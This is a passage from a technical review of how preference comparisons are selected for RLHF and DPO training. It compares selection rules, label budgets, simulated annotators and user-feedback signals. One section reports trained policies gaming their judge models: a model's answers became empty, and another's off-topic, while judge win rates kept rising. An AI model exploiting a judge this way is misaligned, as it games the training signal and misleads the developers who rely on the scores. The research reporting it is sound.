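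They explain the effect with a simplified model in which each teacher, like the student, is a list of weights. Suppose the better teacher's weights have a correlation of 0.3 with the correct weights, the worse teacher's 0.1, and the student's 0.6. Imitating either teacher could make the student worse. But subtracting the worse teacher's weights from the better one's leaves a direction that points partly towards the correct weights. The difference also contains the teachers' errors, but when there are many weights, these are usually unrelated to the student's errors, so a limited amount of training in this direction improves the student overall.

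Clear gaps also produce more consistent labels. At a gap of 0.2, the worse response wins 45% of comparisons, so training on a single label from such a pair pushes the policy in the wrong direction almost half the time.

### Nine rules on the same prompts

Melikidze and colleagues tested rules for both ideas in ActiveUltraFeedback, their selection pipeline. For each of about 60,000 prompts, they collected responses from 30 open-weight models with between 0.5 and 671 billion parameters. They worked through the prompts in batches of 64. For each prompt, an ensemble of 20 small heads estimated every response's score and uncertainty, and a rule picked two responses. A judge model, Qwen 3 235B, rated both from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following, and the one with the higher average became the preferred response. The researchers retrained the heads after each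 batch.

Two of the rules are new, and both are designed to pick pairs with large gaps. DeltaUCB, described in the previous section, picks the pair with the largest gap that the uncertainty ranges allow. Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) draws a plausible score for every response and picks the response with the highest score, then draws new scores and picks the one with the lowest. With responses A, B and C, DRTS picks A–C about 60% of the time. Otherwise it picks B–C, the same pair as DeltaUCB.

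Melikidze and colleagues judged each resulting dataset by training a policy on it with DPO and, separately, a new reward model. Both started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT. The policy column below shows the average gain on four benchmarks covering mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general answers. The last column shows the reward model's gain on RewardBench 2. All scores run from 0 to 1.

| Rule | Pair it picks | Average gap in judge score | Policy gain | Reward-model gain |
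|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaQwen | Qwen 3 32B over Qwen 3 0.6B, always | 1.63 | 0.137 | 0.100 |
| DRTS | Sampled best and sampled worst | 2.78 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | Largest plausible gap | 2.59 | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| MaxMin | Judge's best and worst of all 30 | 3.32 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| Random | Any two | 0.96 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| UltraFeedback | Best of four and one of the others | 0.94 | 0.036 | 0.287 |
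| Double Thompson sampling | Two likely winners | 0.27 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| InfoMax | Maximum uncertainty | 0.51 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| MaxMinLCB | Safest choice and its strongest rival | 0.18 | 0.016 | 0.230 |

The four rules with gaps above 1.5 all improved the policy much more than the rest did, and maximum uncertainty gave about a third of the gain that random selection gave. The researchers treat policy differences below 0.008 as noise, so DRTS and DeltaUCB are tied. Their threshold for reward models is 0.02, so maximum uncertainty didn't clearly beat random selection there.

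Gap size can't be the whole explanation. Random pairs did poorly even though their average gap was 0.96, well above the level at which gains stopped in Geng and colleagues' experiments. Many of these pairs may have had almost no gap despite the high average. They were also scored by a different model from the one Geng and colleagues used, so the two scales may not match.

The experiment is also a poor test of the case for close calls, because it didn't include Zhao and Jun's rule. Maximum uncertainty mostly picked small, older models, whose quality varies a lot, and even its winning responses scored only 3.67 on average, against 4.52 for random pairs. MaxMinLCB produced close calls between good responses, with average scores of 4.86 and 4.68. But the labels came from a judge that agreed with people only 62.7% of the time on a standard set of comparisons, so an expert might be able to tell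 apart responses that this judge can't.

### How secure the gains are

One benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, accounts for much of the average policy gain. Without it, the average gains are 0.083 for DRTS, 0.077 for DeltaQwen, 0.067 for DeltaUCB and 0.036 for random selection. The new rules still beat random selection, but DeltaQwen no longer leads DRTS.

The reward-model result is weaker than the policy result. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated the two new rules with five random seeds, the policy gains averaged 0.114 for DRTS and 0.101 for DeltaUCB, still more than twice the single result for random selection. The reward-model gains fell to 0.277 and 0.282, about the same as random selection's 0.278. Tuning may explain part of the fall, because the researchers tried up to 12 combinations of settings for each uncertainty-based rule and chose between them using the same benchmarks. Random selection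 has no such settings to tune.

DRTS's advantage over random selection also depends on the training method. With SimPO, a variant of DPO that adjusts for response length and needs no reference policy, random selection gained 0.166 and DRTS gained 0.181. That difference is about the size of SimPO's variation between seeds. Random selection with SimPO beat DRTS with DPO, so changing the training method improved results more than changing how comparisons were selected.

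Clear gaps also require some bad responses. Restricting DRTS to the 15 largest models cut its policy gain from 0.112 to 0.017, while a pool of the five largest and five smallest models gave a gain of 0.090. Developers who follow the usual advice and draw both responses from the current policy may have few clear gaps to choose from. They could add responses from weaker models, but these would be less like what the policy writes.

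### What one-sixth of the data saves

Melikidze and colleagues report that 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons chosen by their rules trained better policies than 60,000 chosen at random. They base their claim to need only one-sixth of the data on the 10,000 figure. DPO levelling off after a few thousand comparisons doesn't fully explain the result, because the smaller sets did better than the full random set. Reward models needed about 40,000 chosen comparisons, two-thirds of the full dataset, to match training on all of it.

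The experiment didn't save any labels, because the judge scored all 30 responses to every prompt in advance so that the researchers could test many rules. In real use, DRTS and DeltaUCB would need labels only for the pairs they pick, but MaxMin would still need the judge to score every response.

The researchers estimate that generating all the responses took 600 GPU-hours, scoring them another 600, and selection and retraining 32. If these times scale proportionally, choosing 10,000 comparisons would take about 100 GPU-hours for responses, 7 for judging and 5 for selection. Using 60,000 random pairs would take about 40 for responses and 40 for judging. With a judge model, the smaller dataset would therefore take more computing, about 112 GPU-hours against 80. If people labeled the pairs at $1.30 each, the smaller dataset would save $65,000 in labeling.

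The total also leaves out the labels in the large preference dataset that had already trained the Skywork reward model under the ensemble's heads. Because of that training, the ensemble's estimates were useful from the first batch. A developer working in a field with no good reward model would probably save fewer labels.

### Why one pair of Qwen models was enough for DPO

DeltaQwen applies Geng and colleagues' method to a single pair of models. It always treats the larger model's response as the winner, so it needs no labels. It gave the best policy gain with DPO but by far the worst reward model.

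For DPO, this may be enough because the policy needs only a useful direction. A reward model, however, has to rank responses that neither Qwen model wrote. If its training data contains responses from only two models and the larger model's always win, it can fit the labels by detecting that model's style, such as its phrasing or layout, without learning to recognise a correct answer. Melikidze and colleagues also blame the lack of variety. Even for policies, the fixed pair lost its advantage with other training methods. With SimPO, it gained 0.145, compared with 0.166 for random selection.

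### Filtering by margin

Some of the strongest evidence in favour of clear gaps comes from filtering datasets that already have labels. *Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) defines the margin of a labelled comparison as the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's. A large positive margin means the scores strongly support the label, and a negative margin means they contradict it.

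One argument for keeping comparisons with large margins is that label errors make a model underestimate reward gaps. If one label in ten flips at random, for example, a true gap of 3 looks like about 1.8. Keeping large-margin comparisons counteracts this because errors rarely reverse them. It can also make the model overestimate the gaps, so training has to stop before that happens.

The method combines margins from two sources, an existing reward model and a small policy trained with DPO on 2,000 of the comparisons, and keeps only comparisons that score well on both. It selected 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 comparisons in UltraFeedback to train an eight-billion-parameter model. After adjusting for length, a judge preferred this model's answers to a reference model's 19.5% of the time, compared with 17.3% when training used the full dataset and 12.3% when it used a random 6,000. Selecting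 the 6,000 required all 60,000 labels, so the method reduced training time but not labelling.

Deng and colleagues also compared subsets of 2,000 pairs chosen by the reward model's margin alone. On UltraFeedback, the win rate was 91% for the largest positive margins, 73% for margins near zero and 26% for the most negative ones, against 83% for random selection. But on Anthropic's dialogues, the largest margins did slightly worse than random selection, 82% against 84%. The reward model scored well on benchmarks but didn't suit that dataset.

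The results for negative margins seem to contradict those of Muldrew and colleagues, who looked for comparisons where the label would show that the policy was confidently wrong. But they chose comparisons before labelling, while negative margins are selected afterwards. If a model is right about its large gaps 95% of the time, choosing large gaps before labelling means about 5% of the labels will contradict it. Choosing the most negative margins after labelling keeps only those contradictions, and in a noisy dataset many of them are bad labels. A developer could tell the model's mistakes from the annotator's by having a second annotator check surprising labels.

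### Prompts that divide the policy's responses

Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, choose prompts instead of pairs. The policy generates five responses to a prompt, and an existing reward model scores them and estimates the probability that each would beat each of the others. Preference variance is the average squared distance of these probabilities from 0.5. It ranges from 0, when all the responses score the same, to 0.25.

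If four responses to a prompt score equally and the fifth scores 3 points lower, the variance is 0.08. If two responses to another prompt score equally and the other three score 3 points lower, it is 0.12. The largest gap is 3 points in both cases, but the second prompt produces more pairs with a clear winner.

Guo and colleagues prove that the size of a prompt's average DPO gradient is at most a constant times the cube root of its preference variance. Prompts with very low variance therefore can't change the policy much. The bound doesn't show that high-variance prompts will change it a lot, or that the change will be an improvement.

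In their experiments, training on the half of the UltraFeedback prompts with the highest variance gave a length-adjusted win rate of 36.2%, against 34.9% for a random half and 34.8% for the lowest-variance half. The gap was slightly wider on prompts from Chatbot Arena, where the figures were 36.2%, 33.6% and 32.9%. Choosing by variance also beat choosing by the largest reward gap on two other datasets, even with a one-billion-parameter reward model.

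In another test, training on the top 10% of prompts gave 34.3%, against 32.5% for the full dataset. Guo and colleagues call the UltraFeedback labels in that test human, but Melikidze and colleagues describe UltraFeedback as synthetic data that relies on a judge. The test also had no random 10% for comparison, which matters because Deng and colleagues found that a random 10% can come close to the full dataset, with 31.5% against 32.3% in one of their set-ups.

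Unlike margin filtering, this method can save labels because it scores the responses before anyone labels them. But it requires five responses per prompt and a trained reward model.

### A close call for whom?

There is also evidence for close calls when the gap is measured by the policy's implied rewards. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) selects comparisons with small implied reward gaps, because they produce larger DPO gradients, and reports matching training on the full dataset with 10% of the data. But Deng and colleagues found that training on comparisons with implied reward gaps near zero did slightly worse than training on random ones on all three of their datasets.

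Part of the conflict comes from treating the gap as a fixed property of the comparison, when it can differ between annotators, a reward model and the policy. Let q be the probability that an annotator prefers response 1, and p the probability of that preference under the policy's implied rewards. Averaged over possible labels, the DPO update is proportional to q − p. This average is zero if both are 0.5, because opposite labels cancel out, and also if both are 0.95, because the policy already matches the annotators' preferences. The update is large when annotators clearly prefer one response but the policy's implied rewards for the two are similar. For example, q − p is 0.45 when q is 0.95 and p is 0.5.

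Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, turn this into a selection rule. They rank comparisons by

alignment potential = |gap according to a reward model| − |gap implied by the policy|.

A high value means that the gap between the two responses is large under the reward model but small under the policy. For two different starting models, training on the 40% of comparisons with the highest values produced better policies than selecting comparisons by either gap alone. The same reward model also supplied the labels, so the experiment shows which comparisons are worth training on, but not which ones need a human label.

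A label is useful to a reward model if the model can't already predict it, which favours comparisons where the model's estimate is uncertain. A policy can still benefit from a predictable label. Melikidze and colleagues saw reward-model accuracy and policy quality diverge when they tried a Skywork reward model as their source of labels. It scored 0.839 on RewardBench 2, against 0.744 for their judge, but policies trained on its labels were significantly worse.

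Developers who use DPO can focus on the comparisons that help the policy. With PPO, the reward model also has to rank the policy's new responses, which may be close together, so uncertain comparisons could matter more. Neither main experiment settles this, because Melikidze and colleagues trained policies only with DPO and similar methods, and Zhao and Jun only chose the best of eight responses.

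### A typo, a proof and a dangerous request

Two responses might be identical except for a typo in one. The reward model's features for them barely differ, so it predicts a gap near zero with little uncertainty. A rule that picks the smallest gap would choose this pair, while Zhao and Jun's rule and DeltaUCB would probably both skip it. But if 95% of annotators notice the typo and choose the clean version, the Bradley-Terry gap is about 3, a clear gap, because the formula measures how consistently people choose, not how much the difference matters. A judge that scores quality from 1 to 5 might give the two responses almost the same score.

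Whether to label a pair containing a correct proof and a confidently wrong one depends on the reward model's current predictions. If the model's ranking of the two proofs is uncertain, Zhao and Jun's rule is likely to send the pair to an annotator. If the model scores the wrong proof clearly higher, that rule treats the order as settled. DeltaUCB might still pick the pair, because it favors large gaps in either direction, and a label from someone who can check the proof would expose the mistake.

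Huang and colleagues found an example in which a reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 points above the correct one, while the policy favoured the correct answer by 5.5. Subtracting the policy's signed gap from the reward model's gives 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average, so a filter using that difference would keep the bad label. Their measure gives 0.7, which is below average, so a filter using it would drop the label. Someone buying labels should probably send such a strong disagreement to an expert instead of dropping it.

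Guo and colleagues' example of the third case is a request for help hacking a computer, where one response complies and the other refuses. Most annotators would prefer the refusal, and a good reward model already predicts this, so another human label would improve it very little. A policy that still complies half the time could learn a lot from the same comparison. The developer can get the label from a judge model for about a cent, train the policy on it, and save the annotators for requests where it is less obvious whether to refuse.

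## Experiments comparing selected labels with random ones

A selection rule is worth using only if it beats choosing comparisons at random, with the same number of labels and the same training method. Two studies from 2026 seem to conflict on this. Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind combined uncertainty-based selection with continuous updates and needed less than a tenth of the labels that offline training needed. A month later, *Random Is Hard to Beat* reported that Muldrew and colleagues' rule did not consistently beat random selection with newer models.

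### Four methods and one simulated annotator

Asghari and colleagues started with a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model that had gone through supervised fine-tuning but not RLHF. They drew 202,000 prompts from an internal collection covering writing, coding, mathematics and other subjects. They used 200,000 for training, with one comparison per prompt, and set aside 1,000 for tuning and 1,000 for the final test.

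The researchers used a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, trained on real human feedback, in place of human annotators. For each comparison, they scored both responses with this model, used the Bradley-Terry formula to convert the difference in scores into the probability that each response would be preferred, and sampled the label from those probabilities. They chose a reward model much larger than the policy because they wanted its preferences to be more complex than the policy's behaviour, as human preferences may be.

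They compared four methods, all of which collected labels in batches of 64:

- In the offline method, the researchers collect every label before training begins.
- In the periodic method, each round lasts 400 batches, or 25,600 labels, and a new reward model and policy then train from their original starting points.
- In the online method, the current policy writes 16 responses to each prompt, and the simulator compares two of them picked at random.
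- In information-directed exploration, the simulator instead compares the pair whose predicted winning chance varies most across the 100 members of an epistemic neural network. The rest works much as in the online method.

Sixteen responses make 120 pairs, and labeling some of them is nearly useless. One prompt asked whether a comment about water-rich foods was positive or negative. The pair with the least variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing, and the pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral."

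The researchers used the simulator to estimate the chance that a policy's response beats the starting model's on each of the 1,000 test prompts, then averaged these chances to get the policy's win rate. With fewer than 20,000 labels, information-directed exploration reached the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000.

### The affirmative nudge

Online RLHF often improves a policy for a while and then makes it sharply worse. A developer can go back to an earlier version or lower the learning rate, but Asghari and colleagues found that both remedies sacrificed performance. They added a small constant to the learning signal instead, which they call an affirmative nudge. For each response in a pair, the update changes the log-probability in proportion to

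p − ½ + ε,

where p is the reward model's estimate of the chance that this response beats the other one, and ε is the nudge. A separate penalty keeps the policy close to a moving average of its own recent weights.

Suppose, for illustration, that p is 0.9 for the better response and ε is 0.05. Without the nudge, the signals are +0.4 for the better response and −0.4 for the worse one, which add up to zero. The nudge changes them to +0.45 and −0.35, so the pair gets a small net push upwards. Two evenly matched responses, which would otherwise have no effect, both become slightly more likely.

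Asghari and colleagues show that the nudge prevents the collapse but don't explain why. One plausible reason is that lowering the probability of a response raises the probability of other texts, which may not be any good. The nudge favours text that the policy wrote, which is usually at least coherent.

### How much of the gain comes from selection

The tenfold figure compares information-directed exploration with offline training, and the two methods differ in much more than which pairs get labels. The offline policy has no nudge, and its reward model never learns from a newer policy's responses. The offline policy also trains on random pairs of its own responses, while the online policy trains partly on the responses that the reward model scores highest and lowest out of 16. The online policy does this for the 64 prompts in the labelled batch and for 64 more that get no labels.

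The fairest test of selection compares information-directed exploration with the online method. Both use 16 responses, the nudge and the same kind of policy training, but information-directed exploration labels the most uncertain pair and the online method labels a random one. Their reward models also have different output layers, though Asghari and colleagues report that the larger output layer didn't help the other methods. Information-directed exploration did best, which is evidence for selection. They conclude that online learning and uncertainty-guided exploration each bring enormous gains, but they give a figure only for the two together. A team that already collects labels online shouldn't expect selection to cut its labelling bill by a further factor of ten.

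The study also provides little evidence about short rounds. The periodic method first retrained after 25,600 labels, so at 20,000 labels it had not yet collected any on an improved policy's outputs. Rounds of 2,000 labels might have achieved much of the online gain. The researchers also developed all four methods by trial and error, so the size of the differences depends partly on how well they tuned each one.

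An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers did test selection by itself. Dwaracherla and colleagues kept the policy, Gemini Nano, fixed. Gemini Nano wrote 100 responses to each prompt, and a selection rule picked two of them to receive a simulated label. The trained reward model then chose the best of 100 responses to each test prompt. Double Thompson sampling matched the performance of 30,000 randomly chosen pairs using about a tenth as many labels.

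Dwaracherla and colleagues found that picking the pair with the most variance, the rule used in the 2026 study, did very well early on but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. They suspected that the rule kept refining the scores of responses already known to be poor. This may matter less when the policy is improving, because the policy produces fewer of those responses, but the 2026 study didn't compare the rule with double Thompson sampling.

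### The thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues also project that their method would match, with a million labels, what offline training would achieve with a billion. To get this figure, they fitted the curve

win rate = 1 − ½ · (n/a)^(−b)

to the results of each method, where n is the number of labels and a and b are constants that they estimated separately for each one. They then extended both curves.

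If the gain is 10 at 20,000 labels and 1,000 at a million, b must be about 2.2 times as large for information-directed exploration as for offline training. The projection is very sensitive to that ratio. With a ratio of 2.0, the gain at a million labels would be 500, and with 2.4 it would be about 2,400. The projection also assumes that the offline curve holds at a billion labels, 5,000 times the largest number used in the experiment.

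The formula assumes that both methods would approach a win rate of 100% with enough labels. If offline training levels off below 100%, no number of labels would let it catch up, and the ratio would be meaningless. The experiment itself measured a gain of a little over ten.

### Random selection in 27 settings

*Random Is Hard to Beat* covers four open models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. Each went through supervised fine-tuning and then online DPO, in which a judge model labelled pairs of the policy's latest responses. The prompts came from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and from UltraFeedback, with 10,000 examples in each of the three sets. Each run had two versions with the same labelling budget, one using random pairs and the other using Muldrew and colleagues' rule, which takes the prompts with the highest entropy and then the pairs with the largest implied reward gaps.

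The judges ranged from DeBERTa, a small, weak reward model, to the GPT-5 family. Between them were a strong reward model from Skywork and a safety-focused one called Beaver. The researchers also tracked average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks to see whether a policy lost general ability as it learned to score higher with its judge.

The study compared random selection with the selection rule in 27 combinations of prompts, judge and model, averaging results over random seeds. Random selection had the higher win rate in 17 of them, including all six with GPT-5 judges, and the selection rule did in the other 10. The table shows some of the more telling cases, with changes in benchmark accuracy in percentage points.

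| Prompts, judge and policy | Win rate, random | Win rate, selected | Accuracy change, random | Accuracy change, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| UltraFeedback, GPT-5, Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa, Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% | 96.7% | −5.3 | −2.1 |
| Harmlessness, Beaver, Gemma-2B | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.6 | +0.1 |
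| UltraFeedback, Skywork, Gemma-2B | 53.0% | 56.0% | −9.6 | −9.4 |
| UltraFeedback, DeBERTa, Llama-3.2-3B | 80.7% | 43.9% | +1.1 | −9.4 |

A win rate of 49.0% means that GPT-5 judged the policy trained on selected pairs to be no better than the model it started from. Many of the other differences are small compared with the variation between seeds, so a split of 17 to 10 doesn't prove that random selection is better. But these results give little evidence that the rule has a general advantage.

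The rule was also slow. A cycle of choosing comparisons, labelling them and updating the policy took 181 seconds on one GPU, against 9 seconds with random selection. The delay matters less when people provide the labels. If the GPU costs $4 an hour, the extra 172 seconds cost about 19 cents, less than a single human label at $1.30. The rule would therefore pay for itself if it saved one human label per cycle, but in these experiments it didn't reliably save any.

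### Empty answers that won

In one run, the researchers trained Gemma-2B on harmlessness prompts with Beaver as the judge and tracked 16 of its responses. The responses averaged 206 characters at the start. After 200 steps, 10 of the 16 were empty, and from step 500 onwards all were empty. The win rate still rose above 70%, presumably because an empty answer can't contain anything harmful.

Llama-3.2-3B failed differently under DeBERTa. Asked what naphthalene does, it replied with a remark about an election. Qwen3-1.7B reached a win rate of nearly 98% under the same judge while losing more than five points of benchmark accuracy. In all these cases, a team looking only at the judge's win rates would have thought training was going well.

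*Random Is Hard to Beat* gives the selection rule some credit for preventing such collapses. With Gemma-2B on harmlessness prompts, random selection lost an average of 9.6 points of accuracy under Beaver and 12.4 under DeBERTa, while the selection rule lost almost none. Random selection's standard deviations across three seeds were 15.9 and 14.1 points, which suggests that one or two runs failed badly and the rest were fine.

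The rule gave no such protection on UltraFeedback. Under Skywork, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-1.7B lost more than nine points whether the pairs were chosen by the rule or at random. Under DeBERTa, Llama lost accuracy only when the rule chose the pairs. There were so few runs that the rule's success with Gemma on harmlessness may have been due to chance.

### Where the two designs differ

In both studies, the current policy generates several responses and an AI model labels some of the pairs, but the studies differ in almost everything else.

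| | DeepMind's experiment | The DPO experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Gemma, 9 billion parameters | Four models, 1.7 to 7 billion parameters |
| Selection rule | For every prompt, the pair on which an ensemble disagrees most | The prompts with the highest entropy, then the pairs with the largest implied reward gap |
| What a label trains | A reward model, which then trains the policy | The policy itself |
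| Random baseline | Random pairs in the online method, though the tenfold figure uses offline training | Random pairs in an otherwise identical run |
| Source of win rates | The simulator that gave the labels | The judge used in that setting |
| Other tests | A few sample responses | Seven benchmarks |

Much of the apparent conflict between these results comes from their different baselines. The same method could show a tenfold gain over offline training and no gain over random online selection, if most of the benefit comes from updating online. But Asghari and colleagues found that selected pairs improved on random ones within their own online method, so the baselines don't explain all of the conflict.

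The selection rules probably matter just as much. *Random Is Hard to Beat* describes its rule as uncertainty-based, but neither the policy's entropy nor the implied gap measures epistemic uncertainty. The researchers list using only one rule as a limitation.

That rule gave mixed results before 2026. When Lin and colleagues tested a version of it against their own rule, it did well with a Gemma model but worse than random selection with Llama-2. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) tested it on summarization with models of three sizes. The rule clearly reduced the number of labels needed at one billion parameters, but the advantage shrank as the models grew, and at 6.9 billion it performed almost the same as random selection.

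### One pair for the reward model, another for the policy

Another possible explanation is what happens to a label after it is collected, though this is inferred from the two studies' designs and neither study tested it.

In DeepMind's method, labelled pairs mainly need to be useful for training the reward model. After each batch of 64 labels, the policy trains on 512 ordered pairs, counting each pair once in each order. Only 128 of those come from the labelled comparisons. The other 384 pair a response that the newly updated reward model scores high with one it scores low. With DPO, the policy learns only from labelled pairs, so each one has to be both informative and a good example to follow.

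These requirements can conflict. Suppose one response gets a date wrong and the other misreads part of the question. The ensemble may disagree about which mistake annotators mind more, and a label would help settle that. A reward model could then use the label to rank hundreds of other responses, while DPO would just make one flawed response more likely relative to the other.

Several results fit this account. Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy without a reward model, but couldn't get results competitive with their online method. Melikidze and colleagues got strong fine-tuning results by choosing pairs with large predicted quality gaps. These pairs resemble the high-against-low pairs that DeepMind's method adds for the policy. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) reports that removing difficult examples improved DPO with all four models and both datasets it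 tested, while reordering the examples made little difference.

*Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, by Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues, suggests there is less reason to give reward models different pairs from the policy. It used an ideal reward model to measure the true reward gap between the two responses in each pair. Pairs with larger gaps were better for training both reward models and policies (with DPO and GRPO), and the easiest 20% of pairs often matched or beat the full dataset. The conflict is only partial, because DeepMind measured uncertainty by ensemble disagreement, and an ensemble can disagree strongly about an easy pair whose winner is obvious to annotators.

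A simpler possible explanation for the poor DPO results is that most labels on the pairs that Muldrew and colleagues' rule picks only confirm what the policy already favours, and DPO learns little from such labels. In that case the problem would be the rule, and a better one might work with DPO alone.

An experiment could separate these possibilities by running DeepMind's variance rule with DPO twice, once on the labelled pairs only and once with added pairs that each match a response the reward model ranks high with one it ranks low. Each version would need its own random-selection baseline. If the two-job account is right, selection should help much more in the second version.

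### Other experiments with two kinds of pair

Two other methods already combine DPO with extra pairs. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* trains an ensemble of reward models alongside the policy. It picks the first response by Thompson sampling, then picks the second response whose comparison with the first is most uncertain. The policy learns from these labelled pairs and from extra pairs labelled by a randomly chosen member of the ensemble. The paper reports two to five times better label efficiency and attributes part of this gain to the extra pairs. In the same tests, the advantage of Muldrew and colleagues' rule over random selection disappeared at the largest model size, while this method beat random selection at all three sizes.

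*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, November 2026) took this further by choosing which prompts need an outside label. The policy generates 20 responses to a prompt, and each head in an ensemble of 20 small reward heads picks the one it scores highest. If their choices are widely split, an uncertain pair goes to a large reward model that stands in for the annotator. If most heads agree, the ensemble labels the pair it is most confident about. The policy trains with DPO on both kinds of pair, but the ensemble learns only from the outside labels, so that it doesn't reinforce its own mistakes.

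To test whether the votes mattered, Singhal and colleagues sent the same share of prompts for outside labels but picked them at random. Across three seeds with a one-billion-parameter Llama model, using the votes gave a higher average win rate at every label budget. Both versions chose pairs by the same rule, so the experiment isolates the effect of prompt selection but doesn't test the choice of pair.

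Some other results make selection look less important. A single run with outside labels for only 15% of prompts reached a win rate of 66.2% using about 10,400 labels. The standard version used about 27,000 to reach 64% to 65%, so many of the labels it requested seem to have been unnecessary. When the researchers checked 6,381 of the ensemble's own labels, 76.4% matched the outside reward model's.

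The win rates also came from the reward model that had supplied the labels. On AlpacaEval 2, which uses a GPT-4 judge, the method was clearly ahead with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, but no method was clearly ahead with the small Llama model. On Arena-Hard, which also uses an AI judge, an eight-billion-parameter model trained with the method scored 17.2 after a correction for style, up from 17.0 before training. Two of the competing methods lowered the model's score.

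Over three runs, the method used about 82,000 labels and 160 GPU-hours, compared with 192,000 labels and 67 GPU-hours for ordinary online DPO. At human labeling prices, using fewer labels would save about $143,000, far more than the extra 93 GPU-hours would cost. But some of that saving comes from letting the ensemble label the easy prompts, and would remain if someone picked the prompts at random.

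None of this replicates the DeepMind result, and there appears to be no independent replication yet. Replicating it would be difficult because the prompts are internal to Google and because Asghari and colleagues say they didn't intend to give enough detail for others to reproduce their results.

### What a simulated annotator leaves out

Every new label in these experiments came from an AI model. Simulation lets researchers collect hundreds of thousands of labels and give each method the same annotator. Lin and colleagues used a reward model because fresh human labels on every new batch of responses would have cost too much. But the simulated annotators are easier to learn from than people in several ways.

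DeepMind's simulator follows the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, and its reward models assume the same formula. Singhal and colleagues' annotator is simpler and always chooses the response with the higher score. Neither simulates fatigue, changing preferences, or the effect of how instructions are worded.

People are less reliable than this. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's recorded preferences between texts, and they failed to notice 91% of the swaps. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many annotators have no settled opinion to report, especially on questions of value. In the data they studied, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed 18.6% of the majority verdicts on whether a prompt was harmful.

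Selection could make this problem worse. In a simulation, every pair takes the same time to label, and the label's noise depends only on the reward gap. Real annotators may take longer on the pairs that a rule picks, and may be more easily swayed by length or tone when judging them. If a rule halves the number of labels but each one takes twice as long, the developer saves no annotation time.

A simulator's preferences can also differ from people's. The simulator that Dwaracherla and colleagues built in 2024 predicted about 75% of the human labels in Anthropic's data. Some of the mismatch is ordinary disagreement between people, but some is probably error, and a policy that learns the simulator's errors will look better when the same simulator judges it. DeepMind's simulator and policy also both come from Google's model families. If they represent text in similar ways, the simulator's preferences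 may be easier for the reward model to learn than a person's. This is speculation, but a test with human labels would rule it out.

The limited checks with people gave mixed results. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) compared an AI judge with four annotators, who made 250 comparisons for each result. People and the judge agreed on which method was better in all six cases, which somewhat supports using AI evaluators. However, the baseline in some of those cases was a model trained on random labels, and a difference from that baseline is easier to detect than a small difference between two selection rules.

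Experiments with existing human labels are also inconclusive. Gleave and Irving found no significant gain from using ensemble disagreement to select summary comparisons, while Zhao and Jun's rule beat random selection on Anthropic's data. Both experiments used labels people had already given to a fixed set of responses, so neither tested selection while the policy was changing. Outside RLHF, *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) tested four selection rules for detecting hate speech on TikTok. None reliably beat random sampling, whether the labels came from people or language models. This result is only loosely relevant because the task was to classify single posts, not compare responses.

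A direct test with new human labels would not be very expensive. A company could train two copies of a policy online, one with 10,000 labels on random pairs and the other with 10,000 on selected pairs. At $1.30 each, the labels would cost $26,000, and 1,000 comparisons between the two finished policies would cost another $1,300. Those comparisons would measure the win rate with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, though several runs would be better than one.

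Time is a bigger obstacle. Batches of 64 mean about 156 updates, and if annotators take two hours per batch, the experiment lasts 13 days even if they work around the clock. The company could let the policy keep training between batches, but the labels would arrive after the policy had changed, a delay that didn't occur with DeepMind's simulator.

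## Reading feedback from users' conversations

Users of a deployed assistant constantly react to its responses without being paid. They also have real tasks to finish, unlike simulated annotators or people comparing answers to someone else's prompt. But their reactions are harder to interpret than labels, and few of these reactions compare two responses.

### Ratings, actions and messages

Nearly all production signals have more than one plausible meaning, whether they are explicit ratings, actions such as copying a response, or follow-up messages.

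| Signal | One reading | Another reading |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | The response was good | It complied with a request that it should have refused |
| Copying the text | The user has a use for it | The user is taking it elsewhere to check or repair |
| Sending the same prompt again | The response failed | The user wants a second version |
| Leaving | The task is finished | The user gave up |
| "Thank you" | The response worked | The user is being polite |
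| "Make it shorter" | The response was too long | The user is refining a good draft |

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu et al., 2025) measured how common different types of message are in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4o classed 27% of users' messages as initial requests, 40% as new requests, 27% as further attempts at the same task with feedback, and 5% as repeats without feedback. Only about 1% expressed praise, because satisfied users often end the conversation. Messages with corrective feedback outnumber praise by about 21 to 1.

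Some of that apparent criticism may simply continue the conversation. In one example, a user asks what wearing a hood signifies in a fictional world, then how different social classes there see it. GPT-4o classed the second question as feedback, but it could come from a reader who enjoyed the first answer. *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorted messages in newer conversations differently, classing 57% as extending or building on the previous task and only 3% as further attempts or revisions. The models and users also differed, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a classifier that treats extensions as complaints will mark good responses as failures.

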